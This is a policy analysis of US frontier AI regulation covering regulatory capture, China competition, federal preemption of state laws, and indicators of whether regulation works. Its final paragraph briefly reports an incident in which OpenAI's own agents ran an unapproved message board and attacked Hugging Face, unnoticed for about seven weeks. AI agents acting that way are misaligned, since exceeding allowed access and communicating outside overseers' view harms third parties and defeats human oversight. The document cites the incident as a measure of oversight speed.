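Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The leading developers have an obvious interest in rules that keep out newcomers. But the thresholds they propose would do little to keep newcomers out, because the duties would fall on the leading developers themselves and spare most of the rivals trying to catch up. A low threshold, or none, would serve that purpose better because the duties would also fall on start-ups.

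Regulation can make a market more concentrated. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology firms they used by 15% soon after the EU's privacy law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small firms, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

A start-up that crossed the threshold would already be spending billions of dollars on compute, so $20 million in compliance costs would not decide whether it survived. A release test is a greater danger to newcomers. If the leading developers wrote the test, they might base it on methods that only they used, and a rival with a different design could wait months for approval.

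So far, though, developers seem to have used their influence mainly to weaken rules. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Trump's June order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry's latest victory".

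Influence can also work through careers. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised the study, now works at OpenAI. These moves show how few people understand the subject, and that a regulator will have to hire from the same small group as the companies. They don't suggest that anyone acted improperly.

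Regulatory capture is a strong objection to letting the industry write standards, but a weaker objection to having standards at all, because developers already write their own rules when there is no regulator. A captured regulator could still be worse than none if its approval made people trust unsafe models. Funding the regulator publicly, publishing the reasons for its decisions and having the government write the standards would reduce the risk of capture, but all of these are harder to arrange through a body that the three largest developers design.

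### Losing ground to China

The concern about China is mostly that regulation would delay American developers. The state laws impose no waiting period, so American developers' results under SB 53 are little evidence of how a licence would affect them. A 30-day review before release would delay sales, but the developer could keep working on its next model during that month. A limit on training or internal use would reduce the American lead more directly.

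Chinese developers face compulsory checks too, and since August 2023 have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The checks are mainly about political content, but they did not stop DeepSeek from coming close to the American leaders in January 2025. Some rules could even help America keep its lead. For example, if developers must guard their models against theft, a foreign government is less likely to steal years of their work.

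The June export controls may have done more commercial damage than any of the state laws. Foreign companies learned that they could lose access to Anthropic's best models overnight, and some may now prefer Chinese open models, which nobody can withdraw once they have been copied. The evidence on China is therefore mainly a reason to avoid long delays and unpredictable bans, and gives little reason to object to published frameworks, incident reports or audits.

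### Whether federal law should override state law

Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to remove them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and tie broadband funding to them, and the Federal Communications Commission was later to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. By late April 2026, the administration had missed deadlines for carrying out the order, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* reports that a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general had written to Congress opposing an override.

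Frontier developers so far face only three sets of state rules, and these are much alike. This weakens the usual argument for overriding state laws, which is that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. A company could meet every reporting deadline by always using the shortest, and the audit it commissions for Illinois would examine the same framework it publishes in California.

A better argument is that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. Illinois legislators will in practice decide that companies based in San Francisco need audits, though most Americans have no vote in Illinois. California accepted similar reasoning within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides any city or county law on the subject, according to the text published by the California Legislature.

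However, states have acted while Congress has not. CSIS calls them test beds, and comparing them will soon be informative because only one will require developers to undergo audits. ARI would let federal law override state law only where Congress had set strong standards, and only on the same narrow subject. Meeting the federal standards would not exempt a company from stricter state ones or protect it from lawsuits.

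Timing matters as much as scope. If Congress cancelled the state laws at once but the federal duties began eighteen months later, as most of those in the SAFE AI Act would, the largest developers would have no binding frontier rules in the United States in the meantime. Amodei and others expect AI to advance faster than ever during that period. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one took effect.

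### Signs that regulation is working or failing

A year without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence for or against regulation. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without regulation, about 99 years in 100 would pass without one anyway. More common events will provide better evidence, and some of the evidence will arrive on known dates.

California's first summary of incidents is due in 2027. If it lists a handful while developers' own posts and court papers describe dozens, the reporting duty will have failed. SB 53 also made it riskier for companies to make specific promises in their safety frameworks. If the frameworks become vaguer after January 2026, that would suggest the law had made companies more careful about legal wording but had little other effect.

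The auditors hired under the White House Accord should start work before the compulsory audits in Illinois, which begin in 2028. If the voluntary auditors publish serious criticisms and the companies act on them, compulsory audits will add less. If the Illinois auditors find faults that the voluntary ones missed or kept private, that would be good evidence for making audits compulsory.

A regulator with power over model releases would be working well if it gave written reasons and courts upheld most of its decisions. It would be failing if it treated similar models differently depending on how well their makers got on with the president, or if new companies kept reaching the frontier in other countries but stopped doing so in the United States.

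The most useful measure may be how long it takes someone to act after the first sign of a problem. In 2026, about seven weeks passed between OpenAI first seeing the unapproved message board and tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If developers with legal duties and outside examiners start catching such faults within days, while developers without them still take weeks, that will be strong evidence that regulation caused the improvement.
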